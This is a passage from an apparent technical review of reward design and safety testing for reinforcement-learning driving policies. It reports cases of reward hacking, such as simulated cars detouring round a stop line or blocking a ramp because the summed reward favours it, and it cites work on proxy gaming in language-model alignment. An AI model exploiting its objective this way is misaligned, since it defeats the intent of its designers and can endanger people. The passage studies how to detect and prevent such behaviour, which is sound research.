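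In tests by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but by stopping early it gave up an average of 10 to 44 per cent of that reward, depending on the environment. If people's weights in the example were really 3 and 2, a designer who allowed for an angle of 37 degrees would stop at a true reward of 26 when 30 was available. For a car, the designer would also have to estimate the angle and measure distances between large neural networks, which the researchers say may take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

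### Staying close to ordinary driving

Laidlaw and colleagues limit how far a policy can move from a baseline, such as typical human driving, instead of limiting how long it trains. When people drive normally on the on-ramp, higher speeds go with shorter journeys, so average speed correlates with the true reward under the baseline, as their definition requires. The correlation no longer holds when a car stops on the ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do.

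Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation for the same substitution, but they measured it on driving by their own learned policies. A designer who checks a reward only against recorded human driving could therefore miss the problem.

The central theorem in *Correlated Proxies* guarantees a minimum improvement over the baseline:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [training gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

The gains are measured in standard deviations of each reward under the baseline, and r is the correlation. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the new policy differs from the baseline in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. D grows quickly when the new policy does things that are rare under the baseline, and the theorem does not apply if it does anything the baseline never does.

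With a correlation of 0.8 and a training gain of 1, the true gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.5 if D is 1. If D is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen. The practical advice is to subtract from the training reward a penalty that grows with D.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on the on-ramp, using average speed as the training reward and the negative of total journey time as the true reward. The baseline imitated a standard model of human driving. The table gives the median of five training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

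| Policy | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Baseline | −2.28 |
| Average speed, with a penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Average speed, with a penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

With the right penalty, a reward that had led to a blocked ramp produced better traffic flow than the human-like baseline. But when the penalty was a quarter of its best strength, the true reward fell to −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty.

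The researchers chose the best penalty strength by checking the true reward, which a designer often cannot measure. They also tuned the training settings so that reward hacking would occur without a penalty. The experiment therefore tests the remedy but cannot show how often reward hacking arises. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same merging task to test a different remedy.

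### Driving results that point the other way

In several driving experiments, more training made the car safer or more useful. In Gigaflow's lane-merging test, for example, the crashes disappeared with practice.

A difference in rewards could explain why this looks like the opposite of Pan and colleagues' result for much the same manoeuvre. Each Gigaflow agent earned reward for reaching its own destination, so a car that never merged had little to gain. In the on-ramp task, the policy earned reward for the average speed of all cars, so it could sacrifice one car to speed up the rest.

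Other failures also faded with better training, including Roach's waiting at green lights and its early habit of standing still. Jaeger and colleagues' larger mini-batches are only an apparent exception because they in effect weakened the optimisation: a car that stands still on a clear road earns almost nothing under Roach's reward.

More training is less likely to fix the Tartu car's detour round the stop line or the hurried driving that Cornelisse and colleagues saw in self-play, because both policies had already learned to drive well enough to exploit the reward.

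The evidence therefore fits the view that the effect of stronger optimisation depends on the kind of interaction between reward terms. Stronger optimisation should make an interaction in the objective more common, and should often remove one that exists only in training. This is an interpretation of separate experiments, and Pan and colleagues' test of finer control does not fit it neatly. In that test, the true reward fell while the training reward hardly changed, so a policy can get worse without becoming noticeably better at earning its training reward.

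Both effects can also occur in the same car. With more training, the car less often has to choose between braking hard and risking a crash. But when it does, a policy that has learned its reward well will take the risk whenever the reward weights give that option the higher expected reward. Total crashes could therefore fall steeply with training while a growing share of the remaining ones came from risks taken because they raised the expected reward.

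*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems and argues that large general-purpose models can make reward hacking worse. It selects cases for being surprising, so it does not show how often stronger training makes reward hacking worse and how often it goes smoothly.

### An experiment that could decide

None of the driving studies above trains policies at several scales on the same summed reward and measures safety independently at each scale. Gigaflow's merging test comes closest, but it covers one scene and one reward, and reports whether cars got through.

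A fuller experiment would keep the reward terms, weights, discount factor, termination rule and maps the same. It could use three network sizes, with five training runs for each, and save every policy after 1, 10 and 100 billion steps. Saving more policies in between would help locate any sudden shift. At the pace of Distelzweig and colleagues' training, 15 runs with a small network would take under two weeks, although larger networks would need longer. Mini-batch size should stay fixed, or vary in a separate test, to separate its effect from that of scale.

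The safety measure must not be used in training. It could count near misses, and collisions by severity, in traffic controlled by other policies, because copies of the same policy could share habits that hide faults. If the best policies averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents, as Gigaflow's did, observing about ten incidents would take 30 million kilometres of simulated driving, about 2 per cent of the distance Gigaflow covered in training.

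The experiment would also need scenes that force a choice, such as a ball rolling out too late for gentle braking. Crash totals alone could fail to show that the car is growing more willing to take risks, because they also depend on how skilfully it drives.

| Result as the return rises | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer crashes, and fewer risks taken in the forced choices | The early failures came from inexperience or an interaction in training |
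| Fewer crashes, but more risks taken in the forced choices | Skill is hiding a fault in the objective |
| More crashes, and more risks taken in the forced choices | A fault in the objective outweighs the gain in skill |

Comparing the five runs at each scale would be another check. If the runs with the highest returns also took the most risks, the reward itself would probably be the cause. The result would apply only to the reward tested, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with a reward like Roach's, which is known to cause trouble early in training.

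## How to tell an interaction from a faulty term

When a trained car drives dangerously, an engineer has to decide which part of the reward to change. A car that keeps cutting in on other vehicles might have a faulty progress term, too small a collision penalty, or two terms that are dangerous only in combination. Researchers can narrow down the cause by retraining the car without some of the terms, rescoring a corrected version of a bad drive, learning a separate value for each term, or varying the weights.

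### Training with and without each term

The most direct test is a factorial experiment, which means training a policy on each combination of the suspected terms. Two terms need four versions of the reward: one with neither term, one with each term alone, and one with both. The rest of the reward stays the same, because a policy with no reward would learn nothing. The invented figures below show two possible outcomes.

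| Suspected terms in the reward | Unsafe drives if the terms interact | Unsafe drives if the first term is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 1% |
| First only | 1% | 19% |
| Second only | 2% | 2% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |

In the middle column, the first term alone adds nothing to the 1 per cent baseline and the second adds 1 point. If their effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 2 per cent. The interaction is the excess over that figure:

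20 − 1 − 2 + 1 = 18 percentage points

The final rate is the same in the right-hand column, but the first term alone produces nearly all the danger, and the interaction is 20 − 19 − 2 + 1 = 0.

Intermediate results are harder to interpret. With rates of 1, 4, 5 and 20 per cent, the same sum gives an interaction of 12 points. On a multiplicative scale there is no interaction, because one term multiplies the risk by four, the other by five, and the two together by twenty.

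Each rate should be averaged over several training runs, since policies trained on the same reward can differ widely. The interaction combines four rates, so it is noisier than any one of them. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a single run per version gives the interaction a standard error of 10 points, and even an interaction of 18 points could be due to chance. Five runs per version reduce the standard error to about 4.5 points.

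The number of training runs rises quickly with the number of terms. Eight terms have 256 combinations, or 1,280 runs at five runs each. At 20 hours a run, the pace of Distelzweig and colleagues, that is nearly three years on one machine. Testing only the 28 pairs would take about five months, because the pairs share runs. It requires 37 versions of the reward: the full one, eight with one term missing and 28 with two missing. Starting from the full reward also helps to catch a danger that needs three terms at once. Building up from pairs would miss such a danger, but removing any one of the three terms from the full reward makes it disappear.

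A factorial test can show that a single term does not cause the failure on its own, but it does not settle the dispute over whether the fault lies in the weights or in adding the terms together. In the earlier hazard example, with a collision penalty of 10 in every version, only the car trained on both progress and comfort fails to brake, so the test shows an interaction. If the collision penalty is 20, all four versions are safe and there is no interaction.

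The result also depends on what the researcher counts. Without a red-light term in the reward, the car in Tartu that drove round the stop line would probably have run the red light in its own lane. A researcher who counted only red lights run would conclude that the term had no effect and miss the interaction, which shows up in the number of trips into the oncoming lane.

### Side effects of removing a term

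Removing a term also changes how much the others matter. Suppose a car earns 1 point per step for progress and 0.5 for staying in its lane, and a crash deducts 10 points and ends the drive. With 100 steps left, a crash loses the car 160 points in penalty and missed rewards, or 110 without the lane term. If the car crashes more often without the lane term, the term may have prevented crashes only by making the rest of the drive more valuable. One remedy is to replace the term with a constant that gives the same average reward, here 0.5 per step, which keeps the loss from a crash at 160.

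Removing a term can also shift the balance the other way. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that an agent may learn never to move if progress has the lowest weight in the reward. An experiment that weakens the progress term could therefore produce very few crashes just because the agent stays still.

*DriveMLP* (2026) shows how much scale alone can matter. Its reward includes a speed term and a distance term normalised with an exponential function. On a nuPlan benchmark, removing the speed term lowered the score from 90.4 to 87.4, while keeping every term but using the raw distance lowered it to 50.5. Using the raw distance changed the term's shape as well as its scale, but a different normalised shape, the inverse of the distance, still scored 84.9.

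Experiments that remove one term at a time can also miss the cause of unsafe behaviour when two terms reward nearly the same thing, such as speed and distance gained. If either term alone is enough to cause the behaviour, removing just one changes nothing, and both wrongly appear harmless. Only removing both together would reveal the cause.

### What published ablations leave out

An ablation is an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. Many driving papers include one for the reward, but a literature search found no study that trains a driving policy on every combination of its reward terms. The nearest design is in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), which trained over 500 policies to control simulated human arms in tasks such as pointing at a target. It first used a task bonus or a distance term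 alone, then combined them, and finally added a penalty for effort. It also varied the weights one at a time.

Driving ablations usually add terms in a single order. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a planner called ZTRS, which chooses among thousands of fixed four-second paths. Its reward has the same form as the NAVSIM score, so it is not a plain sum. The researchers grouped the reward's measures into safety, progress and comfort, and tested the results on a NAVSIM benchmark.

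| Groups in the training reward | No at-fault collision | Progress | Consistency between successive plans | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

The overall score rises partly because each addition makes the training reward more like the benchmark. But the collision score falls slightly, which a reader who looked only at the overall score would miss.

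The table covers three of the seven possible combinations. Even one more, safety with comfort, would show whether progress and comfort interact when safety is present. If the two had independent effects on the collision score, that version would score

98.6 + 97.8 − 98.4 = 98.0

A score of 98.6 would instead mean that comfort did harm only in combination with progress. Confirming differences this small also requires several training runs. Li and colleagues report overall scores of 85.3 and 85.5 for two runs of the full method, but not how much the collision score varied. In a separate comparison, adding only the penalty for inconsistent plans raised the collision score from 97.5 to 97.8, so comfort terms do not always lower it.

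*MindDrive* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added penalties one by one to a driving system built on a language model. The system first learned by imitating expert drives. During reinforcement learning, it gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for any event on the penalty list, which also ended the drive. The table gives success rates in CARLA.

| Penalties in training | Overtaking | Merging | Emergency braking |
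|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 66.7% | 30.3% | 60.0% |
| Collision | 71.1% | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| Collision and red light | 57.8% | 31.4% | 69.0% |
| As above, plus leaving the route | 73.3% | 27.6% | 65.0% |
| As above, plus stop signs | 75.6% | 32.9% | 68.3% |

With the collision penalty, the car overtook more successfully but merged slightly less successfully. Fu and colleagues suggest that it learned to avoid collisions more proactively, which suited overtaking but not merging. Overtaking success fell sharply with the red-light penalty, and they attribute the fall to "conflicting reward signals".

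The drop in overtaking may come from an interaction between the red-light and collision penalties, but the experiment cannot confirm this. The red-light penalty might lower overtaking by itself, and no version has it without the collision penalty. Adding each penalty also changed the termination rule. The first row used no reinforcement learning, so the second row introduces the training method, the arrival reward and the collision penalty together.

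Chance could also explain the fall in overtaking. The percentages match whole numbers out of 45 routes, so the fall would be from 32 successes to 26. Overtaking also recovered when the next penalty was added, although the two supposedly conflicting penalties were still in the reward.

*CAR-VLA* (2026) reports a clearer trade-off between safety and progress. It took a model trained on example drives and applied reinforcement learning with one reward for driving quality and another for correctly formatted output. On NAVSIM, progress rose from 86.3 to 93.5, while the collision score fell from 98.6 to 97.1 and the time-to-collision score from 98.0 to 96.7. Adding a third reward, based on the geometry of where the planned path ends, made the combination safer, raising the collision score to 98.4, but reduced progress to 88.2. The ablation does not include a version with the geometry reward but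 without the driving reward, so it does not show whether the geometry reward improves safety generally or only offsets the pull towards progress.

Reward terms with independent effects can make a score rise and fall as they are added, if some help and others hurt, so this pattern does not prove an interaction either. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) trained a currency-trading agent on seven successive rewards. Performance fell at the second, recovered over the next three, dipped at the sixth and peaked at the seventh, which the paper presents as a sign of interaction.

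### Editing a bad drive

Designers can check much of this without retraining. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a drive in which the car behaved badly, changing it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and calculating the return of both versions. If the worse drive scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. They dislike calling such cases "reward hacking" because the term implies that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

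Their test compares only the totals, but comparing the terms one by one also helps locate the fault. Suppose a car runs a red light and finishes its trip in 60 seconds. In the edited version, it brakes hard, waits, and takes 18 seconds longer. The reward gives 10 points for arriving and deducts 0.1 per second, 2 for running a red light, and various amounts for discomfort.

| Term | Ran the light | Waited | Advantage of running it |
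|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Time | −6.0 | −7.8 | +1.8 |
| Comfort | −0.2 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Red light | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.5 | +0.3 |

The red-light term correctly favours waiting, so it is not faulty. Neither the time term nor the comfort term could outweigh it alone, but together they do. Removing either would make waiting score higher than running the light, as one would expect of an interaction. If the light stayed red for 30 seconds, the time term would favour running it by 3 points, enough to outweigh the penalty alone. The more natural diagnosis would then be that the red-light penalty is too small relative to the time term.

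A zero penalty for a violation points to a faulty or missing term rather than an interaction. When the Tartu car detoured round the stop line, a zero in the red-light row would have shown that the term did not detect the violation.

The diagnosis depends on how the researcher edits the drive. If the edited car notices the light earlier, it can brake gently and lose no points for comfort. Waiting then scores 0.2 points higher, so the reward favours stopping and the fault is that the car reacts too late. When a safe version of the drive that the car could carry out scores higher, the likely cause is incomplete learning or an interaction in training, although the policy may also lack information it needs, such as a clear view of the light.

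A single safe crossing can also mislead, because the observed car may have been lucky. If one crossing in 50 led to a crash with a 20-point penalty, the average loss would be 0.4 points, enough to make waiting the better choice. Replaying the moment many times and comparing averages would correct for this. It would also make sense to repeat the calculation with the discount factor used in training, which Knox and colleagues leave out.

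### A separate value for each term

Editing drives by hand is slow, and the engineer has to notice the bad behaviour first. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, have the agent itself learn a separate Q-value, or expected return, for each term. Subtracting one action's values from another's shows which terms favoured the choice. For the hazard example with a collision penalty of 10, the differences are:

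| Term | Value of carrying on minus value of braking |
|---|---|
| Progress | −0.15 |
| Comfort | +0.49 |
| Collision | −0.20 |
| Total | +0.14 |

Collision and progress both favour braking, by 0.35 altogether, and comfort outweighs them.

With a dozen terms such a list becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to the smallest set of favourable terms that outweighs all the unfavourable ones. Here that set is comfort alone, but in the red-light case it would be time and comfort together. A set with more than one term is a warning sign, because no single favourable term was enough to outweigh the unfavourable ones.

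The values would be misleading if the agent optimised each term separately, because of the illusion of control. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by updating every term's value using the action with the highest total value. They prove that this method converges to the best policy and the correct value for each term when the problem is small enough to store every value in a table.

They also tried the method with neural networks in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. The agent loses 100 points for a crash and gains 100 for a safe landing. Other terms cover fuel, and shaping terms cover speed, tilt, leg contact and distance from the landing pad. The agent learned to land reliably, but the separate values showed that the shaping terms determined almost all its decisions. Even close to the pad, its actions depended on the speed and distance terms, not the crash penalty.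 This did no harm in the game, but in a car it would be a reason to test situations where the shaping terms and the crash penalty favour different actions.

Separate values can also reveal faults in the learning process. In the version that optimised terms separately, some terms that could only subtract points had large positive values, a mistake that a total value would have hidden. The researchers traced it to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network. Its small early errors grew as later updates built on them.

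Driving researchers already split values in this way, though mainly to make learning easier. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) learns one value for collisions and another for everything else. At the vehicle's top speed of 6 m/s, the penalty is 36,500 points for a collision and 4 for a lane change, so a single value would change sharply near other vehicles. *DriveZero* trains with PPO and estimates the expected return as the sum of eight channels.

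PPO usually estimates the value of a situation rather than of each possible action, which makes it harder to compare two choices directly. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms, the family that includes PPO. *DriveZero* could also compare choices term by term, since it already simulates several candidate actions a few steps ahead and scores the results. But part of its reward is a product of six quality scores, and it is harder to separate each factor's contribution to a product than each term's contribution to a sum.

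Even correct values describe only the policy the agent has learned. They show that the comfort term changed the decision at the hazard, but not how the car would drive if it had trained without that term. Finding that out requires training the agent again without it.

### Varying the weights

Reward conditioning, which gives the policy the reward weights as an input, avoids some of the retraining. A researcher can rerun the same car in the same scene, changing one weight slightly each time, and look for the value at which its behaviour changes abruptly. The car will probably not brake for the hazard once the comfort penalty passes a threshold, and that threshold depends on the collision penalty.

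| Collision penalty | Comfort penalty above which the car no longer brakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.56 |

The threshold moves because the two terms trade off against each other. If raising the collision penalty left the threshold unchanged, the collision term would probably not be measuring the danger, and no change to its weight would fix that.

A single network conditioned on its reward weights can be tested with different combinations of terms set to zero, without retraining. Gigaflow and the Tartu system both drew several penalty weights from ranges that start at zero, so their training covered driving without those penalties. But a conditioned policy also learns from experience under other weights. It may therefore drive well under a reward that would have left a policy trained on that reward alone stuck in poor behaviour, so the method is better at finding interactions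 in the objective than interactions in training. The network may also make a sudden change in behaviour look gradual as the weights vary.

Published sweeps are rare and mostly report averages. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues came close to a sweep by trying 200 random sets of weights, but random draws reveal general trends more readily than the exact point where behaviour changes abruptly. *Driving is a Game* (2025) varied the weights in its planner's reward on a set of difficult nuPlan scenes and found only a minor effect on performance. Removing whole terms, especially progress, reduced performance more. On another benchmark, with more interaction between vehicles, removing the collision terms hurt performance more than it had on the nuPlan scenes. An average over mostly quiet scenes can therefore make a safety term look unimportant, so a sweep meant to find abrupt changes should record each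 scene separately.

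## Finding unsafe behaviour before release

The methods for distinguishing an interaction between reward terms from a single faulty term start with bad driving that someone has already noticed. A car may also have a fault that nobody has seen because the situation that triggers it is rare. Ordinary simulated driving might take a very long time to produce that situation, so testers use search algorithms to steer the simulation towards failures.

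### Searching for the likeliest failure

Almost any driver will crash if the traffic is hostile enough, for instance if an oncoming car swerves across at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat this search as a reinforcement learning task of its own. The tester is a second learning agent that controls the surroundings, such as other people's movements or sensor errors, while the system under test reacts as it normally would. One version of the search works like this:

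1. The simulator returns to a fixed starting situation.
2. At each time step, the tester picks a seed, a number that fixes the outcome of the simulator's random events.
3. The simulator moves forward one step. The tester receives the probability of those events and learns whether a failure occurred.
4. When the run ends, the tester adds up its reward and updates its estimate of how promising each seed is. In later runs it favours promising seeds but also tries some that it has rarely used.
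5. After a set number of runs, the tester keeps the sequence of seeds with the highest total. Replaying them reproduces the failure exactly.

The tester's reward for a run is

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + (R if the run ends in a failure, −d if it does not)

where the p's are the probabilities of the events at each step, R is a bonus and d is the distance by which the run missed a failure. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most probable one scores highest. A crash that needs one event with probability 0.01 and two with probability 0.9 (0.0081 altogether) beats one that needs three events with probability 0.1 (0.001).

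Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft are on course to collide. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their search for failures found one in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. A search that finds no failures does not show that none are possible, because it may have missed some.

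With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. ACAS X exchanges messages between pairs of aircraft to decide which climbs and which descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and got the same instruction, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. These failures resemble an interaction between reward terms, because the rule that separates two aircraft failed when three pairs applied it at once. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, which suggests that the search finds real faults.

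*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search varied the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. It found a collision in all three scenarios, but in two of them the pedestrian was to blame and the crash revealed nothing for the designer to fix. In the third, the car had ignored a pedestrian until they stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues conclude that the search should count only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal rule for assigning blame.

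The tester's reward is also a sum, and it can go wrong in the same way as a driving reward. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that a tester rewarded for likely events may learn to produce only those and never find a failure. For example, if a crash needs unlikely events whose log-probabilities add up to −40 and the bonus R is zero, the tester scores −40. An uneventful run might score −15, with −5 for its events and −10 for missing by ten metres. A larger bonus would rank the crash higher, but the tester still has to come across a crash before it can learn from one. Koren and Kochenderfer used Go-Explore, an algorithm built for tasks with such sparse feedback, and it found failures that other learning methods could not.

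### Comparing two versions of a car

The most useful version of adaptive stress testing for studying reward terms may be the one that compares two systems. Lee and colleagues run two simulators side by side with the same seeds. The tester gains reward when the first system fails and loses it when the second does, so it searches for situations where only the first fails.

A search for failures compared ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace. Across 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed, from 10 of the situations. With the roles reversed, it found 39 in which only TCAS failed, from 22 situations. ACAS X was much safer overall, but it warns later to avoid unnecessary alerts, and this sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast. Random tests had already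 shown the average improvement, and the search showed where reducing needless alerts, a goal resembling passenger comfort, had made ACAS X less safe.

A car's designers could train one policy on the full reward and another without the comfort term, then search for the most likely scene in which only the first policy crashes. If they found one, they could run a factorial test to check whether the comfort term was dangerous by itself or only in combination with other terms. They would also need a control, because two policies trained on the same reward from different random starting points will fail in different places. If the search finds just as many scenes in which only one of these two policies crashes, the comfort term is probably not the cause.

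### Failures between functions that each work

*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures Using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem et al., 2018) examines a closely related problem in conventional driving software. Features, which are separate driving functions such as cruise control or emergency braking, may each work alone, but they share the same brakes and accelerator. For instance, one feature might brake for a pedestrian while another speeds up because the speed limit has risen, and the car fails if the wrong command takes priority.

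With several functions there are many possible conflicts, and a many-objective search pursues them all at once. Such searches generally imitate evolution:

1. The program generates random scenarios, each described by numbers such as vehicle speeds and a pedestrian's starting position.
2. It simulates each scenario and measures separately how close the car came to each kind of failure.
3. It keeps the scenarios that came closest to each failure, even if they were nowhere near the others.
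4. It combines and slightly alters the survivors to make new scenarios.
5. It repeats the process, saving every scenario that causes a failure.

The measurements should stay separate for the same reason as in the earlier example of three policies and two terms. If the program added them up, it might keep scenarios that come moderately close to every failure and discard one that is very close to a single failure.

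This method does not transfer directly to a learned driver. Cruise control and emergency braking both issue commands while the car is moving, so an engineer can see which command the car followed. Reward terms shape the network during training, and the finished network issues a single command. But if the network also learns a separate value for each term, as Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed, a search could use those values to look for conflicts.

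Let c be the number of points by which a safety term favours the safe action, and let a and b be the points by which two other terms favour the unsafe one. The terms interact if neither a nor b exceeds c but their sum does. The search could minimise

max(0, a − c) + max(0, b − c) + max(0, c − a − b)

which is zero when all three conditions hold (apart from exact ties). In the previous section's red-light example, the red-light term favoured waiting by 2 points, the time term favoured running the light by 0.1 points per second of waiting, and the comfort term favoured running it by 0.5.

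| Length of wait | Time term (a) | Comfort term (b) | Search measure | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Waiting |
| 18 seconds | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0 | Running the light, because of both terms |
| 30 seconds | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Running the light, because of time alone |

The interaction occurs only for waits between 15 and 20 seconds. A test with 10-second and 30-second lights would miss it, but a search that repeatedly changed the wait to lower the measure would reach it from either side. A reward with one safety term and eight others has 28 pairs of those other terms, so the search would have 28 objectives. Any errors in the learned values would still affect the search, and it would miss a danger that no safety term detects.

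### Recent tools for learned drivers

Simulation is slow, so much of the work on testing learned agents aims to simulate fewer harmless scenarios. *FairTest* (2026) describes two examples. STARLA uses an evolutionary search guided by a model that predicts which drives will fail. INDAGO trains its prediction model on the situations in which the agent failed during training, and found 50 per cent more failures than the best earlier method. *DreamTest* (2026) replaces the simulator with a learned model of the world to reduce computation. Any failure it finds needs confirming in the simulator, since the learned model may be wrong.

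One drawback of learning from training failures is that an agent's early failures mostly come from inexperience and may look nothing like the risks that a skilled policy takes because its reward favours them. A tester could reduce this bias by using failures from late in training, but there would be fewer of them.

Most tests put one automated car among scripted traffic. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) instead search for scenarios in which several automated cars affect one another, keeping the scenarios as simple as possible. Such tests could expose conventions such as the Tartu policy's giving way on the main road, particularly if the cars run different policies. *Drivora* (2026) makes it easier to compare driving systems by connecting 12 of them to one testing program.

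### Why the training reward cannot be the test

A search for drives with a low training return would find many cases of poor learning, but it would miss unsafe behaviour that arises when reward terms combine, because that behaviour scores well. By the earlier estimate, the Tartu car scored higher by detouring round the stop line than by waiting, so a tester looking for low scores would treat the detour as an improvement.

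Testers need measures that the policy never trained on, such as the smallest gap to another road user, the speed of any impact, and whether the car entered a junction on red by any route. These measures should also use code separate from the training program's. If both programs detect red-light violations by checking whether the car crosses the same painted line, they will miss the same violations.

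The training return is still useful for diagnosis. Once a tester has used the independent measures to find a dangerous drive, they can compare the drive's return with that of an edited, safe version, as in the previous section.

Testing on new maps can show whether the policy has learned to drive or has memorised features of its training roads. The Tartu networks, for example, had trouble with tight turns in CARLA. Testers should also vary traffic-light timing and journey length, since both can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

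Testing in a second simulator can also reveal whether a policy relies on a quirk of the first, such as tyres with too much grip or traffic that always brakes in time. If a car drives safely in one and crashes in the other, the testers have to find out which simulator is less realistic. Two simulators can share a fault, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a test on a real track.

### Detecting reward hacking automatically

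Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tried to automate the search for behaviour that exploits a reward. They revised the paper in January 2026 as *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. Broadly, an evaluator stress test alters details that should not affect a score and checks whether the score changes. For the Tartu car, a tester might extend the stop line across both lanes. A car that waits properly would score the same as before, but one that drives round the line would lose its advantage.

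The 2025 version combines six detectors. One compares the training reward with a measure of the true objective and flags an episode if their ratio is unusual. Another flags an episode when the two stop rising and falling together. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and other small tasks, none involving driving, and judged that 21.3 per cent contained reward hacking. The detectors found 81.7 per cent of those cases, and 78.4 per cent of their flags were correct.

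These figures imply a false alarm on about 6 per cent of normal episodes, so most alarms would be false if reward hacking were rare. If one drive in 1,000 contained hacking, a test of 100,000 drives would produce about 82 correct alarms and 6,100 false ones. The detectors that compare rewards also need a measure of the true objective, and a designer who had one for driving could use it to test the car directly.

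One of the experiments is more directly relevant to combined reward terms. In 600 training runs, Shihab and colleagues varied how closely the reward matched the true objective, how often it gave feedback, and how complex it was. Complex rewards led to 9.4 per cent more reward hacking, while a close match with the true objective reduced it by 31.2 per cent. This fits the view that choosing the right terms matters more than complexity, but complex rewards may differ from simple ones in more than the number of terms.

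Several details give reason to treat the paper cautiously. Fifteen tasks, five learning algorithms and ten random starting points make 750 training runs, so 15,247 episodes is only about 20 per run. Yet the paper reports that most hacking began between episodes 200 and 800, which makes sense only if the researchers recorded a small sample of each run. It also gives two values, 0.808 and 0.863, for the same overall measure of accuracy. The 2026 version describes the method differently but reports the same reinforcement learning results.

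### How many safe kilometres are enough

Even a car that passes every targeted test may have an unacceptable accident rate. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3/n

Developers need about 3 million kilometres of driving without an incident to show with 95 per cent confidence that a car has fewer than one incident per million kilometres. To show a rate below one per 100 million kilometres, a more relevant scale for deaths, they need about 300 million.

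A car that averages one incident every 2 million kilometres is twice as safe as required, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of passing this test by completing 3 million kilometres without one. If one incident occurs, the required total rises to about 4.7 million kilometres. Retraining the car with a different comfort weight produces a new policy, so strictly the count starts again.

At the pace of Gigaflow's training, a simulator could cover 3 million kilometres in under half an hour. But the resulting bound would apply only to that simulator's traffic, and it would be an average over all kinds of driving. If a dangerous situation arises once every 100,000 kilometres, the car would meet it about 30 times in the test. Even if it passes all 30, its failure rate in that situation could still be nearly 10 per cent.

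Targeted search helps by producing the situation thousands of times, but the share of searches that find a failure doesn't measure how often accidents happen. The search of ACAS X found failures in 18 per cent of encounters. In ordinary simulations based on the same model of air traffic, a later prototype failed in about 0.017 per cent, roughly a thousand times less often. In the search, the tester chose the events that led to failure, and those events would rarely occur naturally.

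To get from a search to a rate, testers need to know how often each situation occurs. Imagine that the search finds a car hitting pedestrians who step out from behind a parked van. The testers then simulate 10,000 such encounters, with walking speeds and distances as common as they are in real life, and the car crashes in 50. If a car meets this situation once every 20,000 kilometres, it adds

0.005 / 20,000 = 1 crash per 4 million kilometres

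or a quarter of a limit of one per million. Adding up the known situations gives only part of the total, because the search may have missed others. Targeted search and long random drives therefore complement each other: the first finds particular dangers, and the second limits how much all of them can add up to.

### Standards and public roads

Developers can use safety standards to address a faulty reward. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from an inadequate design even when nothing has broken, and a reward that makes dangerous driving score highest would fit that description. Under UL 4600, a developer makes a safety case, an argument supported by evidence that the product is acceptably safe. For a learned driver, that evidence could include the reward terms, their weights, the termination rule and the results of the tests above.

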